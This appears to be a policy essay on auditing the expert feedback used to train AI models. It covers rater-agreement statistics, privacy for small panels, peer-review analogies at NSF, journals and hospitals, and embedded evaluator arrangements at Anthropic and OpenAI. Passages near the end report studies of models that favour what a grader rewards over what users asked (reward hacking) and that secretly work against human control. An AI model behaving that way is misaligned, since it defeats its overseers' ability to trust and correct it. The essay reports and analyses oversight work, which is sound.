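A second panel can't be expected to match the first more closely than qualified experts usually match each other. In medicine, OpenAI's HealthBench paper reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the released judgments and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases, so they agreed on 77.5%. The two figures must measure different things, because an overall rate can't be higher than the whole range it summarises. Because the data is public, readers can work out which figure to use.

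Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for causes of the disagreement. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information a doctor would need, compared with 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Fuller questions would therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because ambiguous or missing information explains only about 3% of its variation. Some of the rest may come from physicians being inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. No HealthBench physician marked the same case twice, but the paper cites a study in which pathologists who re-examined the same breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

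Agreement was worse in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised with a rubric for 90 minutes, then rated 360 model answers to invented users on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness, using five-point scales. They differed most over answers about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, and least over attention disorders. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for setting proper boundaries, because almost none reminded users that they were talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the other gave a 4.

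Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. The interviews support that conclusion, but one more line in the instructions could have specified whether an answer needed the reminder. The psychiatrists would then have given closer marks, even if they still disagreed about the rule.

Experts in law and finance usually agree more, at least when a rubric divides the work into small questions. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports excellent agreement among lawyers who checked step-by-step legal reasoning against a list of issues. The table below compares results from several studies. Most of the corrected figures are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The psychiatrists' figures are intraclass correlations, which use a roughly similar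 scale and measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between answers. The physicians' kappa is an estimate from the published totals. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement.

| Experts | What they judged | Agreement | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 77.5% | about 0.36 |
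| Psychiatrists (Jafari and colleagues) | Eight qualities of an answer | not given | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Lawyers and finance professionals (*PRBench*) | Whether an answer meets a criterion | not given | 0.59 |
| Finance experts (*AgenticFinBench*) | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 85% to 86% | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Finance experts (*AgenticFinBench*) | Which of two answers is better, if either | 71% | not given |

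The last two rows come from the same project. Its finance experts agreed well on whether an answer met a given criterion, but less often on which answer was better overall. A rubric may raise agreement partly by leaving out what experts argue about. In *PRBench*, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but pairs of experts who graded answers against those criteria reached a kappa of only 0.59. *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.986 between graders of financial models. The graders had few disputes about the numbers, but disagreed more about whether someone else could check and maintain the spreadsheet. A high correlation can also hide a consistent difference in scores, because two graders correlate perfectly even if one always gives ten points fewer.

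### A second panel of cardiologists

Suppose that the developer publishes the cardiologists' 100 answers, instructions and 900 marks. A researcher draws 200 of the marks at random. For each one, a new cardiologist who can't see the original mark judges the same answer. The two panels agree on 160 of the 200, or 80%, and each calls 80% of them safe. Only one set of counts fits these figures:

| | Second panel: safe | Second panel: unsafe | Total |
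|---|---|---|---|
| First panel: safe | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| First panel: unsafe | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

With this 80–20 split, chance alone would again produce 68% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

On a common scale this counts as "fair" agreement. The 80% figure overstates the reliability of the unsafe marks, which are the warnings a patient would most want to be reliable. As the table shows, the second panel confirmed 140 of the 160 safe marks but only 20 of the 40 unsafe ones. Random marking would have confirmed 8 of the 40, so the warnings do contain information.

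Kappa depends on how common each mark is, so the same 80% agreement would give 0.60 if each panel had called half the answers safe. The sample is also small. If the 200 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.55, but the true uncertainty is larger because many pairs concern the same answer.

Nor does a kappa of 0.375 make the first panel's labels useless. The developer trains on the combined view of nine cardiologists, which is steadier than any one mark. If single marks have reliability r, a standard formula puts the reliability of the average of k marks at

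kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = 0.375 and k = 9, the result is about 0.84. The formula assumes that individual differences cancel out, but a mistake shared by the whole panel does not. Averaging can also hide a real division. If five cardiologists follow one guideline and four follow another, the developer can learn little from a steady average about which guideline is right.

The comparison cannot show which panel is right. The second panel might have been careless, or both might have relied on the same outdated guideline. To find out, someone would have to look at the 40 disputed pairs, ask the cardiologists for their reasons and check the literature.

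Real studies produce similar numbers. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and two experts judged whether 100 counselling dialogues were harmful. The model agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, but the kappas were only 0.33 to 0.39. *MHSafeEval* calls this strong alignment. The raw rates support that description better than the kappas do.

Language models would be a cheaper second panel, but they can rate consistently and still disagree with experts. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), repeated runs of the same model agreed almost perfectly, with reliability between 0.92 and 0.98. But when the main model grader and the clinicians disagreed, most often a clinician's rating was "best practice" and the model's was "high potential for harm".

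### Whether readers could identify the experts

The main objection to open release is that removing names may not protect the members of a small panel. A colleague who knows that one of the nine cardiologists distrusts a certain drug could look for the person who always marked it unsafe, then read that person's other marks. Vote counts alone can also reveal individual votes. If all nine voted "safe" on answer 12, anyone who knows who sat on the panel knows how each member voted.

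Researchers may have to guess at personal details even when they have no interest in identifying anyone. The HealthBench data did not include physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred each one from the questions that the physician had marked. This was a weak guide, because a physician's most common specialty accounted for only about 42% of their cases on average. Someone trying to identify a particular doctor would combine it with other clues.

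Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit this risk. The publisher adds random noise to a statistic, so that any result would be almost as likely if one person had answered differently. Take two versions of the data, D and D′, that differ only in one expert's marks. A publishing method M is differentially private at level ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

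A smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 1, the published result can change a reader's odds on how one cardiologist voted by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7.

Suppose the developer wants to publish the share of the 900 marks that were "safe". Each cardiologist gave 100 marks. By switching from all safe to all unsafe, one of them could change the share by at most 100/900, or 1/9. The usual method draws noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak. For n experts with equal workloads, the noise has standard deviation

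σ = √2 / (nε)

With nine experts and ε = 1, the noise would be 0.157, or about 16 percentage points. A true share of 80% could easily come out as 64% or 96%, so readers would learn little. With 262 experts, the noise would be negligible, at about 0.5 points. Unequal workloads can remove most of this advantage. If one of the 262 supplied a tenth of all the marks, hiding that person's contribution would require noise of about 14 points.

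Differential privacy also works much better for publishing totals than for publishing the detail others need to examine a disagreement. If the developer published the vote on each of the 100 answers, one cardiologist could affect all 100 results, so the same method would need to add 100 times as much noise to each result. More efficient methods need less noise, but they would all still make nine people's votes unreadable at this level of protection.

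A small panel therefore needs another solution. The developer could tell the cardiologists before they start that it will publish their marks, and let them decide whether to take part. Jafari and colleagues released their three psychiatrists' ratings and described each one's subspecialty, experience and approach to treatment, so a close colleague might well recognise them. Alternatively, the developer could publish the answers and instructions but keep the marks private. A second panel could then repeat the whole task, and a trusted third party could compare the two sets of marks and publish the kappa. The public would have to trust that third party, but could still see the questions and notice if they were badly written.

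### Gaming and dangerous material

A developer that publishes a test also makes it easier for others to train on the questions. *PRBench* addresses this by publishing 1,100 tasks and keeping a further set private. If a later model scores 0.70 on the public tasks and 0.50 on private ones of similar difficulty, it has probably trained on the public ones. This is less of a concern with training feedback, because the developer already trains its own model on it. A rival could copy the feedback, which would hurt the developer commercially but wouldn't make any separate test less informative. If people might use a safety rubric to get around a model's refusals, the developer could delay publishing that rubric until it has been replaced.

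Dangerous material is a stronger reason against open release, because a virologist's marks can reveal a working procedure even without explanations, and delaying publication doesn't make them safer. The developer could still publish the number of virologists, their qualifications, their agreement (kappa), the instructions and harmless sample questions. Outsiders could then spot a panel that was too small or barely agreed, but finding a wrong mark on a dangerous question would require a second group of virologists to read the material in confidence.

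## What confidential peer review keeps on record, and who may read it

Universities, journals and hospitals have long let chosen people read records that the public can't see. In peer review, specialists judge the work of others in their field, often without being identified to the person they judge. The institutions that run it have had to decide what to record, who may read it, who may learn who made each judgment, when to destroy the file, and who checks the whole process. A developer that wants outsiders to check its expert feedback in confidence has to make the same decisions.

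### The National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the basic research at American universities. Under the rules that applied until late 2025, a programme officer usually sent each proposal to three to ten outside experts, then recommended whether to fund it. After the decision, NSF sends the applicant every review it used, with anything that would identify the reviewer removed. If a panel met, the applicant also receives its summary, and rejected applicants receive an explanation. The applicant can ask for most of the rest of the file, but not for reviewers' names or details of other applicants' pending or rejected proposals.

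NSF keeps reviewers' names in a separate file. *Reviewer/Proposal File and Associated Records* says this file lists each reviewer with the title and number of every proposal that person reviewed. NSF staff use it to find reviewers. Courts, other federal agencies and the outside visitors who inspect NSF's work can also receive information from it for specified purposes. NSF keeps these records in locked rooms or behind passwords, and sets no date for destroying them. Some details may have changed since NSF's *Privacy Act; System of Records* (2014) announced amendments to the description.

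NSF treats its files on funded proposals as permanent and transfers them to the National Archives. According to NSF's *Declined and Withdrawn Proposal Case Files*, it keeps electronic files on rejected proposals, including the evaluations, for ten years and then destroys them. After that, NSF may still know who reviewed a rejected proposal but not what they wrote. An auditor of expert feedback would rather keep the evaluations than the names, because rejected judgments matter as much as accepted ones and names matter least.

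NSF has defended its reviewers' anonymity in court and before Congress. NSF (1996) describes a lawsuit whose plaintiffs argued that the agency had to show that individual reviewers had asked for confidentiality. A federal appeals court ruled that NSF's general promise of confidentiality to its reviewers was enough. NSF argues that anonymity makes reviewers candid and that applicants still get to read the criticism in full. In 2013 the chair of the House science committee asked for the reviews of five social science grants that the committee suspected of falling below NSF's standards. Yandell's *NSF Refuses to Hand Over Reviews* reports that the agency refused, citing confidentiality.

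Yet NSF lets some outsiders read the files. Since the 1970s it has invited Committees of Visitors, groups of experts from universities, industry and the public sector, to inspect how its programmes choose what to fund. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Committees of Visitors* (2003) explains the procedure. Between 5 and 25 visitors met for one to three days and read a sample of files, which had to include funded, rejected, returned and withdrawn proposals, as well as borderline cases. The visitors answered a standard set of questions, such as whether the reviewers were qualified and had applied NSF's criteria. They then wrote a report, and the part of NSF they had inspected had to reply in writing.

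The 18 committees of fiscal year 2001 were cheap, costing about $471,000 in pay and travel, or roughly $26,000 each. They also took more than 11,000 hours of staff time, about 610 hours each. They covered 92 programmes that accounted for $1.1 billion of NSF's funding that year. The inspectors followed up 40 recommendations, and managers said they had acted on 24. They had considered the other 16 but found them impractical or were already doing something similar. After one committee asked for better notes on applicants' past work, the whole division adopted a template for these notes.

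The evidence for these improvements was mostly what managers told the inspectors, because NSF did not require anyone to record what happened to a recommendation. A later committee could therefore find it hard to tell whether NSF had fixed an old problem. NSF also did not specify how to draw the sample of files, and practice varied even within departments. If a sample included only well-documented files, the committee would overestimate how well files were documented overall.

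According to NSF's *Committees of Visitors*, visits now take place about every four years, up from every three, and the public may inspect and copy the committees' records. It is less clear how independent future visitors will be. ARCUS, a consortium of Arctic research institutions, wrote in its account of a 2013 visit that NSF's standing advisory committees chose the visitors. In April 2025 NSF abolished 12 advisory committees, including those for geosciences, biology and engineering (NSF, 2025), and its page on the visitors doesn't say who chooses them now. In 2026 the Trump administration dismissed every member of NSF's governing board, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. An AI company that sets up its own panel of visitors could dissolve it even more easily.

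The files are also getting thinner. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a staff memo from December, cut the minimum number of reviews from three to two and told officers to keep most panel summaries to five sentences. It cites a smaller workforce and the backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. A week later, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) made the lower minimum official and allowed NSF staff to do some of the reviews. The summaries should still mention significant differences of opinion, and the individual reviews stay in the file. But a visitor who opens the file four years later will find it harder to see why the panel preferred one good proposal to another.

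### Journals

Journals keep similar files, but hardly anyone inspects them. Many journals follow the advice of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers. COPE's *Fundamental Principles of Peer Review & Peer Review Ethics* describes the usual procedure, in which an editor sends a paper to two or three reviewers. The journal's policy determines who learns whose name. In single-anonymised review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-anonymised review, neither group knows the other's names. Triple-anonymised review also hides the authors' names from the editor. Other journals let authors and reviewers know each other's names.

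Under COPE's *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2025), a reviewer who discovers a conflict of interest partway through must tell the journal immediately and stop reading while waiting for instructions. COPE also wants the journal's records to include the name of anyone who helped with the review. An equivalent rule for expert feedback would require a cardiologist to disclose any marking done by a junior colleague or a language model.

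The Council of Science Editors' *Reviewer Roles and Responsibilities* adds that reviewers should not keep copies of manuscripts. The journal therefore has the only full record of the reports, the authors' replies and the editor's decision. Publishers set their own retention periods, and no outside committee routinely samples the files. COPE can consider whether a member journal mishandled a case, but only if somebody complains.

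Nature automatically publishes the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies with every accepted research paper submitted since June 16, 2025. Authors had been able to opt in since 2020. Reviewers remain anonymous unless they agree to be named. Readers can now see whether a reviewer spotted a weakness, and whether the authors fixed it or explained it away. However, Nature rejects most of the papers it receives, and the reports on those stay private. Readers can therefore identify reviews that were too easy on a published paper, but they can't check whether an unfair review led to a good paper's rejection. Similarly, if a developer published only the marks it used in training, outsiders couldn't check the marks it left out.

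### Hospitals

When a patient dies unexpectedly or a surgeon has many complications, a hospital may ask a committee of doctors to review their colleague's cases. The file typically contains the medical chart, the reviewers' opinions and the committee's minutes. Committee members generally know who wrote what. The doctor under review usually learns the conclusions, and can expect a hearing if the hospital moves to restrict the doctor's right to practise there. The patient usually sees none of the committee's papers, and nearly every US state has a law that limits their use in malpractice suits. State law and hospital policy determine how long the hospital keeps the papers.

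Outsiders check the process and its results more than the reasoning. Accrediting bodies check whether a hospital has a working peer review system. If a hospital restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days over competence or conduct, federal law requires it to report the restriction to the National Practitioner Data Bank. Other hospitals consult the data bank before they take on a doctor, so they learn of the restriction without reading the committee's deliberations. The public can't look up individual doctors there. Data vendors have no government-run equivalent, so a contractor whom one vendor removes for answering at random may be able to sign up with another.

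The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 adds a second, federal system that shields clinicians' reports of errors. Hospitals send their analyses of errors to patient safety organisations, which can pool reports from many hospitals and notice, for example, that the same infusion pump keeps failing. The Department of Health and Human Services lists qualifying organisations for three years at a time. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses protected material that identifies a clinician or a patient faces a fine. The protection has exceptions, including one for criminal cases, in which a judge first examines the material in private. It does not cover the patient's chart, even if the hospital sends the organisation a copy.

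### Rosalie Tung's tenure file

Universities also use confidential reviews to decide which professors get tenure, a permanent post. In *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a university had no special privilege to withhold such reviews from a government investigator.

The university had denied tenure in 1985 to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor at its Wharton School. Tung complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates workplace discrimination, that the university had discriminated against her by race, sex and national origin. She said that her department chairman had sexually harassed her, and that she believed he had sent the personnel committee a negative letter after she insisted on a professional relationship. Most of her department had recommended her.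 The university gave her no reason for its decision, but she learned that the committee had justified it by saying that Wharton was not interested in research on China, which she considered a pretext. The EEOC demanded her file and those of five men who, she said, had been treated better. The university withheld the reviewers' letters, the chairman's letter and the records of the committees' deliberations.

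The university argued that reviewers write frankly because they expect confidentiality. It said that if investigators could read their letters, reviewers would become guarded, tenure committees could no longer rely on what they wrote, and weaker candidates would get tenure. It wanted the EEOC to get these papers only if it convinced a judge that it had a particular need for them, beyond their relevance to the charge. The EEOC answered that it could not tell whether an employer's stated reason was a pretext without looking beyond that reason.

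All nine justices sided with the EEOC. Congress had ended the universities' exemption from the discrimination law in 1972 and had given the EEOC a right to relevant evidence, with no exception for peer review. The Court thought any proof of discrimination was probably in the peer review files, and that the men's files might show that the university had promoted people with weaker qualifications. It also thought that a special test would help employers delay investigations, and that law firms and publishers would soon ask for the same protection.

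The justices accepted that confidentiality mattered to peer review, but they called the predicted harm to academic freedom speculative. They said some reviewers might become less candid, while others might support their judgments with specific examples to avoid accusations of bias. The Court did not try to measure either effect.

The decision did not make the letters public. It was a crime for EEOC staff to publicise them before a court case began, but the ban did not stop staff from showing evidence to the person who had complained. The Court did not decide whether the university could black out parts of the letters, such as the reviewers' names. Federal appeals courts later applied similar reasoning to hospitals. In *Virmani v. Novant Health* (2001), one of them refused to recognise a privilege for peer-review records when a doctor alleged that a hospital had discriminated against him.

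The ruling helps an auditor of expert feedback only by analogy. The EEOC already had a statute that entitled it to the evidence, and the Court declined to add an exception that Congress had left out. Someone without such a statute gains no right to read anything. But the case does show that a vendor can't guarantee a cardiologist that no investigator will ever read her marks, because a confidentiality agreement does not by itself defeat a valid subpoena. The vendor should tell her this before she starts.

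### A record for the nine cardiologists

The scheme below applies these practices to the nine cardiologists and their 900 marks. It is an inference from the practices, and none of these institutions has adopted it as a standard for expert feedback.

| Record | Contents | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Original judgments | All 900 marks under pseudonyms, with the date and time of each and a short reason for it | Developer and auditor |
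| Instructions and rubrics | Every version, with the dates on which it applied | Developer, vendor, auditor and any second panel |
| Conflicts of interest | Drug-company fees, work for rival developers, and what the vendor did about them | Keeper of the identity file in full; developer and auditor in general terms |
| Exclusions | Each mark the developer dropped, who dropped it, when and why | Developer and auditor |
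| Aggregation | The voting rule, the software version, each answer's final label, and the training runs that used it | Developer and auditor |
| Identity file | Names, medical licences, specialties and the dates of the credential checks | A separate keeper; the auditor for a stated reason |
| Retention schedule | The date or event after which the keeper destroys each part | Everyone, including the cardiologists |
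| Access log | Who opened which record, when and for what purpose | Auditor and keeper of the identity file |

The dates on experts' marks can explain an apparent disagreement. Suppose one cardiologist marks answer 37 safe on March 12 and another marks it unsafe on March 16. If the developer changed the instructions on March 14 to cover patients with failing kidneys, the two cardiologists were judging the answer under different instructions. A cardiologist who changes her mind should add a new mark and leave the old one in place, so that an auditor can see both.

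The record of exclusions lets an auditor calculate what they changed. Suppose the developer drops two of the nine cardiologists as careless. With nine votes, this can reverse the majority only where the vote was five to four and both of them were on the winning side. Say that 12 of the 100 answers split five to four. If the two were no likelier than their colleagues to be on the winning side, the probability of a reversal in each case is

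(5/9) × (4/8) ≈ 0.28

and about three of the 12 labels would change. If ten changed, all from "unsafe" to "safe", the auditor should ask whether the developer had removed two careless cardiologists or two strict ones. To find out, she would compare them with the seven who stayed, much as the EEOC wanted to compare Tung's file with the men's. Perhaps the developer says that the two worked too fast. If two of the others worked just as fast but mostly marked answers safe, that explanation looks weak.

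Software can repeat the vote count for all 100 answers, but only another cardiologist can tell whether the reasons make medical sense. Suppose a visiting cardiologist has time to read 20 answers, chosen at random. If ten of the 100 labels rest on faulty medical reasoning, the sample will include at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only three do, the chance falls to 49%. These figures don't apply if the developer picks the sample, so NSF's loose sampling rules are worth avoiding, though its insistence on close calls is worth copying. The visitor could read all 12 of the five-to-four answers and draw the other eight at random.

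Conflicts of interest are awkward to record under a pseudonym. COPE's rule relies on reviewers recognising their own conflicts, but experts who review AI output often don't know whose model they are judging. The keeper of the identity file could check for them, for example by looking the cardiologists up in Open Payments, a federal database of drug companies' payments to doctors. But because that database is public, an auditor who was told which company had paid cardiologist 4, and how much, could search for the payment and find the name. It would be safer for the keeper to tell the auditor only that cardiologist 4 had received a fee from a company whose drug appears in the material.

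Someone outside the developer needs to keep the identity file. According to NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* (2025), the 2025 leak of ICLR reviewers' names came from OpenReview, a platform that many machine-learning conferences use, and it exposed people at other conferences too. The outside keeper could confirm to the auditor that the nine pseudonyms belong to nine different, licensed cardiologists. If the auditor doubted this, she could pick three pseudonyms at random and ask the keeper to show her those people's credentials.

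A fixed retention period like NSF's ten years fits badly because a developer may reuse old feedback in new models. The developer could keep the marks, instructions and aggregation records until five years after it withdraws the last model trained on them, which would outlast most US deadlines for injury claims. The keeper could delete the names much sooner, say two years after the project ends, and retain only each pseudonym, specialty and confirmation that somebody checked the credentials. This would limit the damage from a breach like Mercor's, but nobody could later ask a cardiologist what she meant or discover that one person had used two pseudonyms.

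An access log is easiest to keep if every reader has a personal account. NSF's *Information for panel, site visit or committee of visitor participants* tells visitors that they need a password from NSF staff to open their part of the system. A log can't stop a reader from repeating what she has read. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) describes a reviewer who had a confrontation with an applicant at a conference over his critical review. He then emailed journal editors, naming the applicant and disclosing the proposal's general ranking and what he thought was wrong with it. He admitted the leak, but when nobody does, a log at least narrows the list of suspects. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, adds a legal threat by making reviewers sign a confidentiality certification under penalty of perjury before they see any applications.

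The auditor should also write a public report, and the developer should reply to it, as NSF does with its visitors' reports. To avoid the gap that NSF's inspectors found, the developer would then record what it did about each recommendation and give that record to the next auditor.

A developer's lawyers may reasonably object that a record this complete mainly helps people who want to sue. Statutes keep hospital reviewers' opinions out of many lawsuits, but the cardiologists would have only a contract to protect them. Legislators could extend a similar privilege to experts' comments, though the hospital rule suggests that it shouldn't cover the underlying marks. Until they do, a company may face less legal risk if it keeps poor records than if it keeps good ones.

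### Where the analogy fails

A peer review normally informs one decision about one proposal, paper or doctor. Training feedback affects the answers that a model gives to everyone who uses it afterwards. If a group of mistaken labels led a model to give a wrong dose in one extra answer per thousand, and people asked it a million questions a year about that drug, it would give 1,000 more wrong answers a year. A bad review can also let through a flawed drug trial that misleads thousands of doctors, so the difference is partly one of degree. But those doctors can read the trial and dispute it, which the model's users can't do with the labels.

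Peer review also has someone with a reason to complain, since an applicant whom NSF rejects receives the reviews and will read them closely for mistakes. A patient who gets the wrong dose from a chatbot doesn't know that nine cardiologists marked similar answers. Even with the full record, the patient couldn't trace the advice to any of them, because training blends their marks with much other data. An auditor therefore can't wait for complaints as COPE does.

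Reading individual files, as NSF's visitors do, is also less informative for training data. Each grant proposal's file contains a decision that a visitor can assess on its own. In training data, every label may be defensible while the whole set teaches the model something wrong, for example if certain groups of people appear mostly in conversations labelled harmful. The auditor therefore has to count such patterns across the whole set as well as read a sample. There may also be no equivalent of the programme officer, who weighs the reviews and can overrule a poor one. Software applies the developer's fixed voting rule to every answer.

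Mistakes are also harder to undo in AI training than in peer review. An editor can retract a paper, and NSF can reconsider some rejections. A developer can quickly correct a wrong label in the archive, but it has already trained a model on that label and may have trained other models on that model's answers. It would have to retrain the models or add corrective training, then test whether their advice had changed. To identify the affected models, the developer needs a record that connects each label to every training run that used it, as well as to the experts who gave the marks.

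## Auditors and regulators with access inside AI companies

A developer that keeps a full record of the cardiologists' work still has to decide who outside the company may read it. An appointed auditor is a named outside person or body allowed to read confidential records under agreed conditions. Unlike readers of a published dataset, the auditor can ask the keeper of the identity file whether cardiologists 4 and 7 are the same person, and can read the marks of the two cardiologists the developer dropped. The auditor might publicly report only that nine different licensed cardiologists did the work and that dropping two of them changed three labels. The same arrangement could cover a virologist's marks, which may never be safe to publish.

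All this depends on the auditor keeping secrets. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about a company's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). An auditor of expert feedback could restrict the identity file in the same way and let more colleagues see the marks.

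### A proposal for frontier AI audits

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of the most advanced AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors verify these companies' safety and security claims and assess their practices against relevant standards. The auditors would need secure access to non-public information, because what the companies publish would leave out too much.

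The proposal defines four assurance levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditors must take on trust. The last column of the table applies them to the nine cardiologists, who are not part of the proposal.

| Level | Access and method | With the nine cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, with some non-public information and heavy reliance on the company's statements | The auditor reads the developer's description of the panel and a sample of marks |
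| 2 | A broader look at the company, with internal documents and staff interviews | She also questions the staff who dropped two cardiologists |
| 3 | Deeper and longer access, so that auditors can check more statements themselves | She takes all 900 marks from the developer's systems and recounts the votes |
| 4 | Continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors | Her own software records each mark as the cardiologist makes it |

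Level 1 roughly matches the best current practice, and level 4 is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and think the higher levels need more research. For expert feedback, the step from level 2 to level 3 probably matters most. In interviews, staff can tell an auditor why they think they dropped the two cardiologists, but she needs the marks to check their explanation.

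The paper's many co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of work and would probably get more of it under the proposal. The paper states that its co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices.

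Anthropic can't veto these reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to terms quoted in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what was removed. Donations fund METR, but AI companies also give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use (METR discloses both on its website). The announced terms don't mention expert feedback, so it is unclear whether the six can read it.

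METR had already been studying a narrower question inside Anthropic, how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic.

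The results appeared in November as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader power than the one it announced in October. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

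The assessment did not examine expert feedback, but it shows how much the redaction clause matters. Someone auditing the nine cardiologists' work under the November terms could read all 900 marks and still have to leave out of the report the vote counts, the rubric and the number of cardiologists the developer dropped.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September 2026. In November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described more limited access under agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the project, assessors may get model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, monitoring systems, and "training and evaluation data". That data could include expert feedback, but the project descriptions quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds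 Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) do not mention it.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the clearest terms of access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developer intended. Transluce's staff can read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the reasoning that models write before they answer. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

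OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce sends. OpenAI may also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board committee that oversees safety at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the complete report. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but not for the assessment. Transluce's list of what it may read does not specifically include human feedback.

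Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months at OpenAI examining, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining human control. Their access includes "relevant training data" and records of changes to training. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what the user had asked for. The new access could bring Apollo close to the oversight signal, but the terms don't specify whether it can see the human judgments behind a grader.

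OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under the same rule, an employee of the cardiologists' developer might tell the auditor that the company dropped two cardiologists for being too strict. The auditor could publish this if the log of exclusions supported it. Without a log, the company could decline to confirm the story, and the auditor could report only that it had declined.

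METR's first OpenAI project covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can sample model outputs from training and tests, read the run's monitoring records, and choose what to look for. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an outside assessment.

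The table compares the three arrangements with the fullest public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic, October terms | METR's November report | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Publication | METR publishes, with no company veto | METR published its conclusions | Transluce publishes, but only on released models |
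| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Any non-public information | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | METR's donors; Anthropic provided tokens | Transluce; OpenAI provides computing and equipment |
| Expert feedback | Not named | Not examined | Not named |

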